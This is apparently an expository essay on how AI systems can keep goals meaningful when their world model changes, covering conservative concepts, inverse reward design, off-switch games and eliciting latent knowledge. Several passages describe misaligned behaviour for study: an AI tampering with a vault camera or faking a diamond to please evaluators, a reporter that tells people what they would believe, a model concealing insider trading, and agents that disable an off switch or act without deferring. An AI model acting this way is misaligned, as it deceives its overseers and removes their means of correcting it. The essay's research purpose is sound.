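Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, developed a method for designers who do not know what they have confounded. In their example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in one maze out of 1,000, and the best possible score in a maze is 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average. They proved that if the share of such mazes is no larger than the error that training tolerates, training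 can end with a mouse that pursues the corner perfectly.

Their remedy uses regret, the difference between the best possible score in a maze and the mouse's score. A second program looks for mazes where the mouse's regret is largest, and the mouse trains on those. A mouse that ignores the cheese will therefore keep meeting mazes with the cheese far from the corner. They prove that if training comes within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the mouse stays within ε of the best score however the mazes later change. In their experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still produced the wrong goal.

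The proofs assume that the agent can train in the revealing situations and that the reward there is reliable. The controller could simulate sunny days for training, but the reward would be reliable only if someone said whether a room with a hot sensor and cold air counts as warm, which is the question that splintering raises. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such cases, and suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain there.

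*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also sets out a protocol for language models that uses disagreement. Several judges score the same answers, and a program selects the prompts with the most disagreement for further training. The protocol includes controls, since judges may disagree about an answer merely because it is long or cut off. Disagreement between versions of a goal may likewise come from noise or from a real split in meaning.

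### Staying close to clear cases

Another cautious approach is to narrow the goal. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagine showing an AI 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and then asking it to make a screwdriver. If it has learned the simplest rule that separates the two groups, it may make an extremely small one, because that takes few resources. If it has learned the narrowest rule, it can make nothing, because only the 10,000 examples count as screwdrivers. They want a "conservative concept" that lies between these rules, but they admit that nobody has defined one precisely.

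The reference page *Conservative concept* illustrates the range with numbers. Suppose a person has confirmed that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to some category. From broadest to narrowest, the category could be all the odd numbers, the nine odd numbers from 3 to 19, the seven primes from 3 to 19, or just those four. The page recommends looking for a fairly simple and fairly narrow rule, which would allow some new examples but exclude –1 or an enormous odd number.

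With a narrow concept, people do not have to foresee every way in which a goal can go wrong. An AI that has learned what a burrito is from five good ones and five other objects has no reason to exclude poison if none of the other objects was poisonous. Adding a burrito with one poison to the negative examples may not exclude other poisons. A narrow concept based on the five good burritos might exclude all of them, since none of the five contained any. Similarly, a conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them, and if it found an unusual method that was better in other ways, it could flag that step for a person to check.

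The page also warns that a conservative concept may still contain a few dangerous instances, and that a powerful optimizer would find them. The problem of the easiest reading therefore remains, although a narrower concept should leave fewer dangerous instances.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that a conservative concept could consist of the unambiguously positive cases. The controller would then count the room as warm only if the sensor reading, the air temperature and the comfort index are all high. Under this definition, heating the air at the sensor has at most a 0.05 probability of satisfying the goal. But the building figures don't show which of the other two actions is better, because they give only the probability of satisfying each version separately. Depending on how often the failures coincide, the probability of satisfying all three versions is between 0.35 and 0.60 for heating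 the room and between 0.30 and 0.70 for heating for comfort.

### Treating the stated goal as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She does not think of lava, so her reward gives it no meaningful score, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive through it.

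They assume that a designer is likely to write a reward that leads to good behaviour in that environment:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V).

Here V is the true reward earned by the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the environment Alice designed it for, and β measures how good a designer she is. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer how probable each possible true reward is, given the stated one. Since Alice's maps had no lava, a reward that ignores lava and one that penalises it produce the same behaviour on them. Her stated reward therefore gives no evidence for one over the other, so the robot has to keep both as possibilities.

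The robot then samples a set of possible rewards, finds the lowest score each route gets under any of them, and takes the route whose lowest score is highest. If some sampled rewards penalise lava, the route goes around it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this robot on maps that were 5% lava, and it entered lava in far fewer runs than a robot that took the reward literally. In one test, which resembles the building, two sensors gave matching readings for every kind of terrain in training, but in the new maps lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors identified.

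In a harder version, the robot had no feature for lava and saw only 50 raw measurements of each cell. It still avoided lava when Alice's reward was a linear function of these measurements. All the methods did much worse when the reward depended on a program that classified each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the program sometimes labeled lava as the target before planning began.

The same reasoning helps the controller. When it could not heat the air at the sensor separately from the rooms, it had to warm the rooms to keep the sensor reading high. The instruction to keep the reading high is therefore good evidence that the owners wanted something that heating produces, but poor evidence that they wanted the reading itself.

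### The worst case and the average

Hadfield-Menell's robot judges an action by the version of the goal on which it does worst, and the prudent CoinRun agent judges it by the average over all versions. A third possibility borrows the idea of regret. For each version, one takes the best chance that any action offers and subtracts the chance that this action offers. The action is then judged by its largest shortfall. With equal weights for the three versions, the building figures give these results:

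| Action | Worst case | Average | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the air at the sensor | 0.05 | 0.363 | 0.75 |
| Heat the room | 0.60 | 0.783 | 0.10 |
| Heat for comfort | 0.70 | 0.767 | 0.10 |

None of the rules selects heating the air at the sensor, although it has the highest single probability, 0.99. So the controller can avoid the disaster without knowing which version is right. The rules differ only over the two sensible actions: the worst-case rule selects heating for comfort, the average rule selects heating the room, and the largest-shortfall rule leaves them tied.

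The result of averaging depends on the weights. If the sensor reading and the air temperature split the remaining weight equally, heating for comfort has the highest average once comfort has more than 3/7 of the total weight, or about 43%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object to averaging for a different reason. Maximizing the average of several rewards is the same as maximizing a single reward, their mean, so the agent behaves as if it were certain of one blended goal.

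A subtler weakness of choosing by the worst case is that the choice depends on where one puts the zero of each scale. The table uses probabilities, but one could also measure each action by how much it improves on a reference action. If the reference is heating the room, that action scores 0 on every version. Heating for comfort scores 0.10 on comfort but –0.10 on air temperature, so its worst case is –0.10 and the controller heats the room. If the reference is heating for comfort, the controller heats for comfort. The controller always chooses the reference action unless another action is at least as good on every version. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and expect the best choice to depend on the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) still lists several ways to compute a cautious plan, including taking the worst case for each state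 or for the whole route, and comparing with a baseline.

### What caution costs

If the reference action is to do nothing, an agent can become paralysed. It will act only if acting is no worse than doing nothing on every version of its goal, and each additional version makes this less likely. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) describes a similar trade-off for classifiers that abstain when the plausible hypotheses disagree. This "defensive" classifier can match the best hypothesis whenever it answers, but it has to abstain more often.

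Paralysis can also occur without a reference action. If the controller keeps all 64 versions of the old reward that its refined model allowed, the worst version for any action is the one that gives every mixed environment 0. The worst-case rule then becomes the strictest conservative concept, which counts the room as warm only if all three features are high. A finer model makes such a concept much harder to satisfy. With 50 independent features that each stay normal with probability 0.9, the chance that all of them do is about 0.5%. Every action then scores close to 0, and the agent chooses between them based on tiny differences.

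One unrealistic version can have the same effect. Suppose someone suggests that "warm" included the unheated stairwell. Heating the room would warm the stairwell with probability 0.02, and heating for comfort would do so with probability 0.01. The worst-case rule now selects heating the room because of a difference of 0.01 on a version that is nearly impossible to satisfy. This version doesn't affect the rule based on shortfalls, since neither action falls more than 0.01 short on it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found the same weakness in training, where maximizing the worst score, unlike minimizing regret, can produce the wrong goal if some situations offer only low scores.

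Leaving out a version is more dangerous. If comfort is left out, heating the room comes out best on both the worst case and the average, and if only the sensor reading is kept, heating the air beside the sensor does. Similarly, a robot using inverse reward design cannot be expected to do well unless its set of possible rewards includes a reasonable approximation to the true one. If the robot saw terrain only as colours, for example, the set would probably contain no such reward.

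The average also depends on how many times a version is repeated. A program could easily list the noon reading, the hourly mean and dozens of similar quantities as separate versions. Once there are 33 versions that behave like the sensor reading, and one each for air and comfort, heating the air at the sensor has the best average. The worst case does not change, because the extra versions behave like one already on the list.

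Caution also has a downside when the cautious reading is wrong. If the owners meant air temperature, a controller that heats for comfort succeeds with probability 0.70 instead of the 0.80 it could have had. That loss is small because the two actions have similar effects. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the loss can be much larger in other cases, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids a pot of gold. For death, the cautious rule would treat a patient as dead only if all the definitions agree. That would rule out taking organs from a patient whose heart is still beating, which would harm people waiting for transplants.

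Sometimes none of the versions is right because people have not formed a view. *Beyond the human training distribution* describes a scenario, involving teddies grown from human brain tissue, in which an AI chief executive manipulates people without breaking the law. It clearly gives its shareholders something of value, though it is unclear how this compares with a high share price. Armstrong's reaction is that he would need to think more and know more. An agent could detect such a case because its versions disagree, but the answer it needs does not exist yet.

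### Extrapolating boldly

Coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, takes almost the opposite approach. He suggested that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. The AI would have to predict how people's values would change, as well as which of their present concepts fits a new situation.

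The difference matters when the old concept was mistaken. In the caloric example, every version that fitted people's past judgements might preserve the error, and cautious extrapolation would choose among those versions. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would work out what the same people would want if they knew that caloric does not exist. If the building's occupants understood the cost of heating, they might prefer a cooler room and a jumper. The controller could not learn this from any version of "warm" that agrees with 95 of their 100 past answers.

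In Carnap's terms, the proposal accepts a large loss of similarity in return for better-informed wishes. This makes it much harder to check, because people can compare a version of "warm" with their past answers but not with the answers they would give if they were better informed. The proposal also assumes that better-informed people would agree on enough to guide an AI, which critics doubt. Like the counterfactual about the occupants, it uses terms that an agent in an ontological crisis would first have to define.

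Yudkowsky's proposal is partly cautious, since the AI is supposed to act only where the extrapolated wishes cohere. This resembles acting on what several versions of a goal share. But concept extrapolation gets those versions from past data, while the extrapolated wishes come from a prediction that nobody can test in advance.

### Carnap's criteria as an entrance test

Carnap's criteria are better suited to deciding which versions of a goal a cautious rule should consider than to choosing one version, because each criterion can then serve as a minimum standard for inclusion.

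A version of "warm" can count as similar if it agrees with a minimum number of the 100 past cases. All three versions qualify at a minimum of 95, but air temperature is excluded at 96. The worst-case rule selects heating for comfort at both minimums. The averaging rule selects heating the room at 95 but heating for comfort at 96, where heating for comfort averages 0.80 and heating the room averages 0.775.

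This also makes the choice less fragile than picking a single winner. If similarity alone decided, the occupant who had had a fever could reverse the choice by correcting one answer. With a minimum of 95 or 96, comfort stays on the list after her correction, and the controller still heats for comfort under the worst-case rule. With a minimum of 97, the problem returns, because only comfort qualifies before the correction and only the sensor reading qualifies afterwards.

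Exactness is necessary because the controller needs explicit rules of use to estimate its chances of satisfying a version. Simplicity and fruitfulness keep the list short. The tie that simplicity left among the 64 versions was a defect when the controller had to pick one, but here it supplies three serious candidates. The simplicity standard has to be loose, because a strict one could exclude the comfort index, the most complicated of the three. Ordinary training already favours the simplest rule that fits, which is probably how the CoinRun agent learned to go right.

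Fruitfulness can exclude arbitrary versions, such as one where "warm" means comfortable on weekdays and cold on Sundays, because they support hardly any general statements. A stricter test might also exclude the version based on the sensor reading, because measurements elsewhere in the room do not show what the sensor reads on a sunny day. Heating for comfort would then still do best in the worst case, but the averages would tie at 0.70.

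Under the worst-case rule, the controller has no reason to invent an easy version of the goal, because adding one can never raise any action's score. Under the average rule, an easy version raises the score, and 33 of them decide the outcome. But removing a difficult version can raise the worst-case score. Removing comfort from the list would raise the controller's best worst-case score from 0.70 to 0.80, and removing air temperature as well would raise it to 0.99. The designers therefore have to fix the minimum in advance and keep the controller from influencing the occupants' answers.

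## Leaving the choice of meaning to humans

Cautious extrapolation consults people only when the versions of a goal diverge. One can go further and leave the final decision on everything to people. The building controller would pursue whatever the occupants want instead of any fixed version of "warm". It would treat its idea of their wishes as a guess, and let them correct the guess or stop the controller. The occupants would choose the explicatum, and the controller would only have to learn their choice.

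### Why an uncertain agent gains by waiting

A capable agent might not accept correction, since it can't reach its goal once it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this problem to one decision. A robot that aims to do what is best for a person is considering an action worth U to that person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

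A rational person allows the action only if U is positive. Waiting therefore yields U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones. Its advantage over the better of the other two choices is

Δ = min( E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) ).

The first term is what the robot gains by waiting instead of switching itself off, and the second is what it gains by waiting instead of acting at once. Neither can be negative. Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 9 − 2 = 7 on average, and waiting is worth 9, so Δ is 2. The robot prefers to wait even though it is 90% sure the action is good.

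The same reasoning applies to the meaning of a goal. Suppose the controller has ruled out the sensor reading and thinks the owners meant comfort with probability p and air temperature with probability 1 − p. According to the earlier figures, heating the room succeeds with probability 0.80 if they meant air temperature and 0.60 if they meant comfort, while heating for comfort succeeds with probability 0.70 in both cases. Without asking, the controller can expect the larger of 0.80 − 0.20p and 0.70. If it asks and gets a true answer, it can expect

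0.80(1 − p) + 0.70p = 0.80 − 0.10p.

The value of asking is the smaller of 0.10p and 0.10(1 − p). It is 0 when the controller is certain and highest, at 0.05, when p is 0.5. If each interruption reduces the value by 0.02, the controller should ask only if p is between 0.2 and 0.8.

People also make mistakes. If the owners name the wrong version with probability e and the controller always obeys, its chance of success falls by 0.10e. Asking and obeying is worthwhile only if e is smaller than both p and 1 − p, that is, if the owners are less likely to be wrong than the controller's best guess. In Hadfield-Menell and Dragan's example, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is not a reliable judge, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

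An agent that is certain of its goal gains nothing by waiting for a person's decision, and it loses by waiting if the person might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that estimates a person's preferences with a learned model. If the person is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. An agent that ended its crisis by adopting one definition with complete confidence would therefore also lose its reason to listen to people. Exactness does not cause this problem, because an agent can have three exact definitions and be unsure which one people meant.

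Designers can't make the agent as uncertain as possible, though. In the off-switch simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. In the model, the person's decision is also the only source of information about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. The controller has such a source, since it can watch who opens a window.

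### When the agent knows things that people do not

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the original game's assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows. In its example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version its code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

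| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for the person's answer, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So under the best plan the AI sometimes acts without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational and the AI wants only what the person wants.

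Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer to a person without loss if the person has all the AI's information. If the AI has all the person's information, it never needs to defer. When each has information the other lacks, giving the person more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often.

After a change of ontology, the controller and the occupants each have part of the knowledge needed to choose the new meaning. The occupants know what they wanted, and the controller knows about draughts and cold walls. If the controller could tell the occupants everything it has observed, they could safely make the whole decision. But it may be unable to explain its observations in words they understand, and Garber and colleagues show that adding a limited channel of communication can make deference less common.

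### Assistance with many possible goals

The off-switch game is a kind of assistance game, in which a person and a machine act in the same environment and share a goal that only the person knows at first. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case in which the person's message contains a shutdown instruction as well as preferences. It requires preferences about outcomes and preferences about shutdown to be independent.

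Earlier researchers had solved only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant never sees the plan of the house. A neural network predicts the plan and the player's next moves, and a search program uses these predictions to choose what to build. The simulated player used in training was based on 18 recorded sessions with five people, combined with some planning.

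Real players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions than when building alone. The assistant learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding another assistant only for its own building work. They warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant might stop the player from acting to do the work itself.

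The experiment is good evidence that a machine can be useful while unsure which of an enormous number of possible goals is the right one. But a goal in the game is a grid of 1,100 cells, each containing one of ten kinds of block, counting air, and the player and the assistant use the same grid. The assistant therefore never has to restate a goal in a new world model, as it would if walls turned out not to be made of blocks.

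The assistant must also know how people express their wishes. In a block-building example in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a person wants one of two shapes and can place the next block on top or at the side. To treat a block on top as evidence for one shape, the robot must be right about where the person would have placed it when building the other. In these games, an action's meaning depends on the person's whole pattern of behaviour.

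### The concepts that deference needs

A deferring agent doesn't have to translate "warm" by itself, but it has to know whom to ask and what counts as an answer. In the off-switch game, waiting for the person's decision is useful only because the decision carries information about what is good for the person. If the robot models the person as an ordinary part of the environment, whose choice is a random event unrelated to U, waiting never beats the better of its other two options, acting at once or switching itself off. An agent whose new ontology contains only particles must therefore still be able to tell a finger pressing the switch from a book falling on it, even though both are matter in motion.

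Some alignment researchers find this encouraging, because deference may need only "human", "approve" and a few related concepts. Translating all human values into a new ontology would mean translating warmth, health, fairness, friendship and much more. Designers could study the smaller set carefully, and as long as those concepts work, people can correct the agent's mistakes about everything else.

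"Approve" can split into several meanings, as "warm" did. Suppose that in the controller's old model, an occupant approves a proposal when a green button lights up. Its new model distinguishes four things that had always gone together: the button lights up, an occupant presses it, an occupant presses it after understanding the proposal, and an occupant would still press it after living with the result for a week. The first is the easiest to bring about, since an electrical fault or a wire can light the button. A controller that preferred attainable goals would choose it for the same reason that it chose the sensor reading.

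The set also grows when examined closely. To approve a heating plan, an occupant must understand it, but a complete description of the plan would never end. The controller has to leave out most of the plan's effects, and whether leaving out the noise or the dry air misleads the occupants depends on what they care about. The term "human" also needs clarifying, because the controller must know whether to ask visitors, small children or next year's tenants.

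The argument still has some force because caution usually causes fewer problems with "approve" than with "warm". If the controller counts a room as warm only when every version of "warm" applies, it may find that no action has a good chance of making the room warm. If it counts a proposal as approved only when every version of "approve" applies, it will usually just have to wait and ask again. However, wrongly counting a proposal as approved is worse than wrongly counting a room as warm, because people would lose their means of correcting all the other mistakes.

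### Reporting what is so, or what a person would believe

People can't give informed approval if the agent doesn't tell them what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that protects a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera in the vault will show after any sequence of actions. The AI then searches for actions whose forecasts people will judge to be good. Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the forecast footage would still look perfect.

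The predictor has to represent the tampering in some form, or it could not forecast the picture correctly. The obvious remedy is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about the predictor's internal state. People can supply correct answers for simple scenarios, and the hope is that the reporter will remain honest in complicated ones. But at least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in training:

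- The direct translator finds what corresponds to "the diamond is in the room" in the predictor's model and reports it.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the forecast and reports that.

*Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) describes both the direct translator and the human simulator as maps from the AI's world model to the human one. The human simulator translates only the observations and fills in the rest by reasoning as a person would. In the building, the two would give the same answers almost every day. On a sunny day when the room is cold and empty, the owner checks the sensor reading on her phone and asks whether the room is warm. The direct translator answers no, and the human simulator answers yes.

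More examples of the same kind won't separate the two reporters, because people supply the answers. If they make mistakes, the human simulator even fits the data better, since it reproduces those mistakes. Measuring Carnap's similarity in the simplest way, by agreement on clear cases, can therefore favour the wrong reporter.

Christiano and colleagues look for ways to break this tie and for a counterexample to each. One idea is to have a person plan the tampering and label the result, since the planner knows more than an observer. This works against a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not against one that reasons as well as possible with human concepts. Another idea is to have AI assistants improve human understanding first. That might not be enough, because training may give the predictor knowledge that human-style science could reach only with far more computation.

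Finally, people could adopt the best world model that anyone can find with the available computation. But that model might contain no diamonds or robbers, and people would face the ontological crisis themselves. Christiano and colleagues hope that people would recognize the right correspondence between the two models if they saw it, but they could not describe how this would work for every model. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced their work, calls the mapping between an AI's model and a human one the core difficulty.

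The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another attempt, which rewards reporters whose answers vary more, for example with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator can also earn this reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations consistent with what people see.

These arguments show that a bad reporter is possible, but they don't show that training will produce one. The researchers wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected an idea as soon as they found one plausible way it could fail.

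### Experiments on models that give wrong answers

The first experiments used models that researchers had deliberately trained to give wrong answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 small models to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error if it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the models were trained to accept a sum in "Bob" prompts only if its first digit was one too high.

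They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on Alice's prompts only and applied them to Bob's. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap in accuracy between contexts with wrong answers and contexts with right ones. When trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%. A separate detector, which learned what activations normally look like on Alice's easy questions, could usually distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's.

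The probes worked best on the middle layers of the network. In later layers they sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give instead of the truth, and the training data didn't rule this out. Mallen and colleagues could choose a suitable layer by how well the probes did on Alice's prompts. But the models had learned the facts from human writing before learning Bob's errors, so their concepts were probably already close to ours. The experiments test whether a probe can find a familiar concept when the model gives a wrong answer, but not whether it can translate an unfamiliar one.

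Other early work suggests caution about what such probes find. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) found that probes and answers disagree mostly when one of them is uncertain, so a disagreement need not mean that the model is hiding what it knows. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reviews evidence that probes may pick up truth as judged from another perspective, or what people commonly believe, rather than the model's own assessment. A probe that tracked common belief would be a simple human simulator.

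Later experiments used larger models and less artificial deception. In February 2025, Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, reported on probes that read the activations of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3. The probes separated honest from deceptive answers almost perfectly in several scenarios, including one where the model concealed insider trading, but Apollo still judged them inadequate as a robust defence. In December 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in English. These "activation oracles" could name facts the other model had learned in earlier training, even when the prompt did not mention them.

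An activation oracle resembles the reporter in the vault. Its training also relies on questions whose answers people can determine, so success on them does not show whether it would translate or simulate on questions people can't check.

### Inferring a person's concepts together with their values

An agent that learns from people can also go wrong when their model of the situation differs from its own. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of Alice, who prefers coffee from a bakery to coffee from a fast-food restaurant. She could reach the bakery's courtyard through an unlocked building, but she doesn't know it is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows the way will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

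Their remedy is to infer the person's reward function R and their simplified model of the world, M, at the same time:

P(R, M | path) ∝ P(path | R, M) · P(R, M).

They tested this in simulated mazes whose obstacles had gaps. In the hardest case, a person who did not notice the gaps could reach her preferred goal in only one of three mazes. A program that inferred only the reward was confidently wrong about which goal she preferred, and the joint program was right. When 100 people watched the same routes, 70% were right in this case and at least 98% in each of the others. Their average judgements correlated at 0.970 with the joint program and 0.757 with the reward-only program. These correlations cover only four cases, and the researchers had specified in advance that gaps were what a person might overlook.

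The danger isn't limited to mazes. Rane and colleagues give a bound on how much worse an agent can do if it ignores the person's simplified model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, and the two models' predictions differ by at most 0.1, the bound allows a loss of 9 out of a possible total of 10. That is a worst case, but it means the bound doesn't rule out great harm from small differences in concepts.

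Joint inference changes what the controller can learn from an approval. Suppose the owner always approves plans that raise the sensor reading. A program that infers only her values may conclude that she wants high readings. One that also infers her model of the room can conclude that she wants a warm room and believes that the sensor measures its warmth. Her approvals are then good evidence on ordinary days but poor evidence on sunny ones.

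The people and the machine may also use the same word for different concepts. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) recall the philosopher Quine's example of a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and pointing at more rabbits will not show which. They argue that people and machines therefore need to share concepts, not just words, before they can share values.

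### Simpler models and richer models

One of their examples shows why it matters who has the richer model. Young children think that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. An adult who wants to give a child "more" juice can go by what the child means by the word or by what is in the child's interest, and can tell these apart only because the adult understands volume. When an AI's model is richer than ours, we are in the child's position and may not see the difference between what we ask for and what is in our interest.

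*Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* distinguishes two kinds of translation between world models. Mesatranslation is between people's models and simpler ones. For example, an AI whose goal contains a shallow concept of diamonds might make whatever objects look like diamonds to it and are easiest to produce. The essay predicts that progress in AI will remove most of these problems. Metatranslation is between people's models and richer ones, and the essay argues that it is harder. It compares the gap to the one between us and rats, whose brains recognize objects but probably contain nothing like our world model.

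One reader objected that AI systems were already close to the point where the second problem begins. Another doubted that the gap has to be so wide, because a large organization of human-level AIs thinking a thousand times faster than people might be powerful enough for what people need.

To defer to people, the agent has to translate their wishes into its richer model and its predictions back into theirs. Translating the predictions can be easier than the rat comparison suggests. In Christiano and colleagues' example, the predictor records what is at every point in space, while a person only distinguishes "in the vault" from "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The reporter can find the diamond's coordinates and check which description fits, losing only detail the person didn't ask about. This translation fails if the richer model has nothing that corresponds to the diamond, or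 if people have no word for the most important consequence.

### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude addresses an everyday version of this problem. It tells the model to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally and to ask when something is genuinely ambiguous. For example, someone who wants help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed. The constitution deliberately leaves words such as "good" and "ethical" undefined and says that they have their normal meaning. Where the constitution is unclear, Claude should choose the reading that makes it most coherent, judged by its text, its explanations and the wider intentions behind it. This approach is closer to reflective equilibrium than to Carnap, who wanted explicit rules of use.

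OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, tells the assistant to judge the value of asking a question without calculating it, by weighing the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. In most conversations the assistant should attempt the task and state its assumption or add a question, but it should ask first if a mistake would be serious.

Both rules work well when the user meant something definite that the model has not understood, but they help less when the user's own concept does not determine an answer.

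### When people have no settled answer

People may be in the same crisis as the agent. The building's owners may never have thought about warm air beside cold walls, and the commissioners who tried to revise the definition of death could not agree although they knew the medical facts. People with no settled view may still answer if asked, and the wording or order of the questions can then determine their answer. A controller that chooses the wording would in effect be choosing its own goal.

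A good reply is that people can judge predicted outcomes without defining the concept. The people watching the vault can't follow the plans, but they can judge the pictures. The controller could tell the owner that under one plan the people by the window will keep their coats on, and under the other the heating bill will rise by a tenth. She can choose between these without an opinion on what "warm" means. Christiano, in a talk also called *Eliciting latent knowledge*, argues that we would have much of what safe deployment requires if an AI reported its knowledge in just the most straightforward cases, where there is little doubt about what it knows or how to describe it.

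This reply depends on a reporter that translates honestly, because a human simulator would describe whatever consequences the owner already expected. The agent also has to choose which consequences to mention. If it searches through thousands of plans for the one people like best, it will tend to find plans whose drawbacks don't show up in the description.

Familiar terms also help more when people have trouble understanding than when their values conflict. In a dispute like the one over brain death, where both sides may accept the prognosis, an agent that defers to humans can only wait or follow whoever has the authority to decide.
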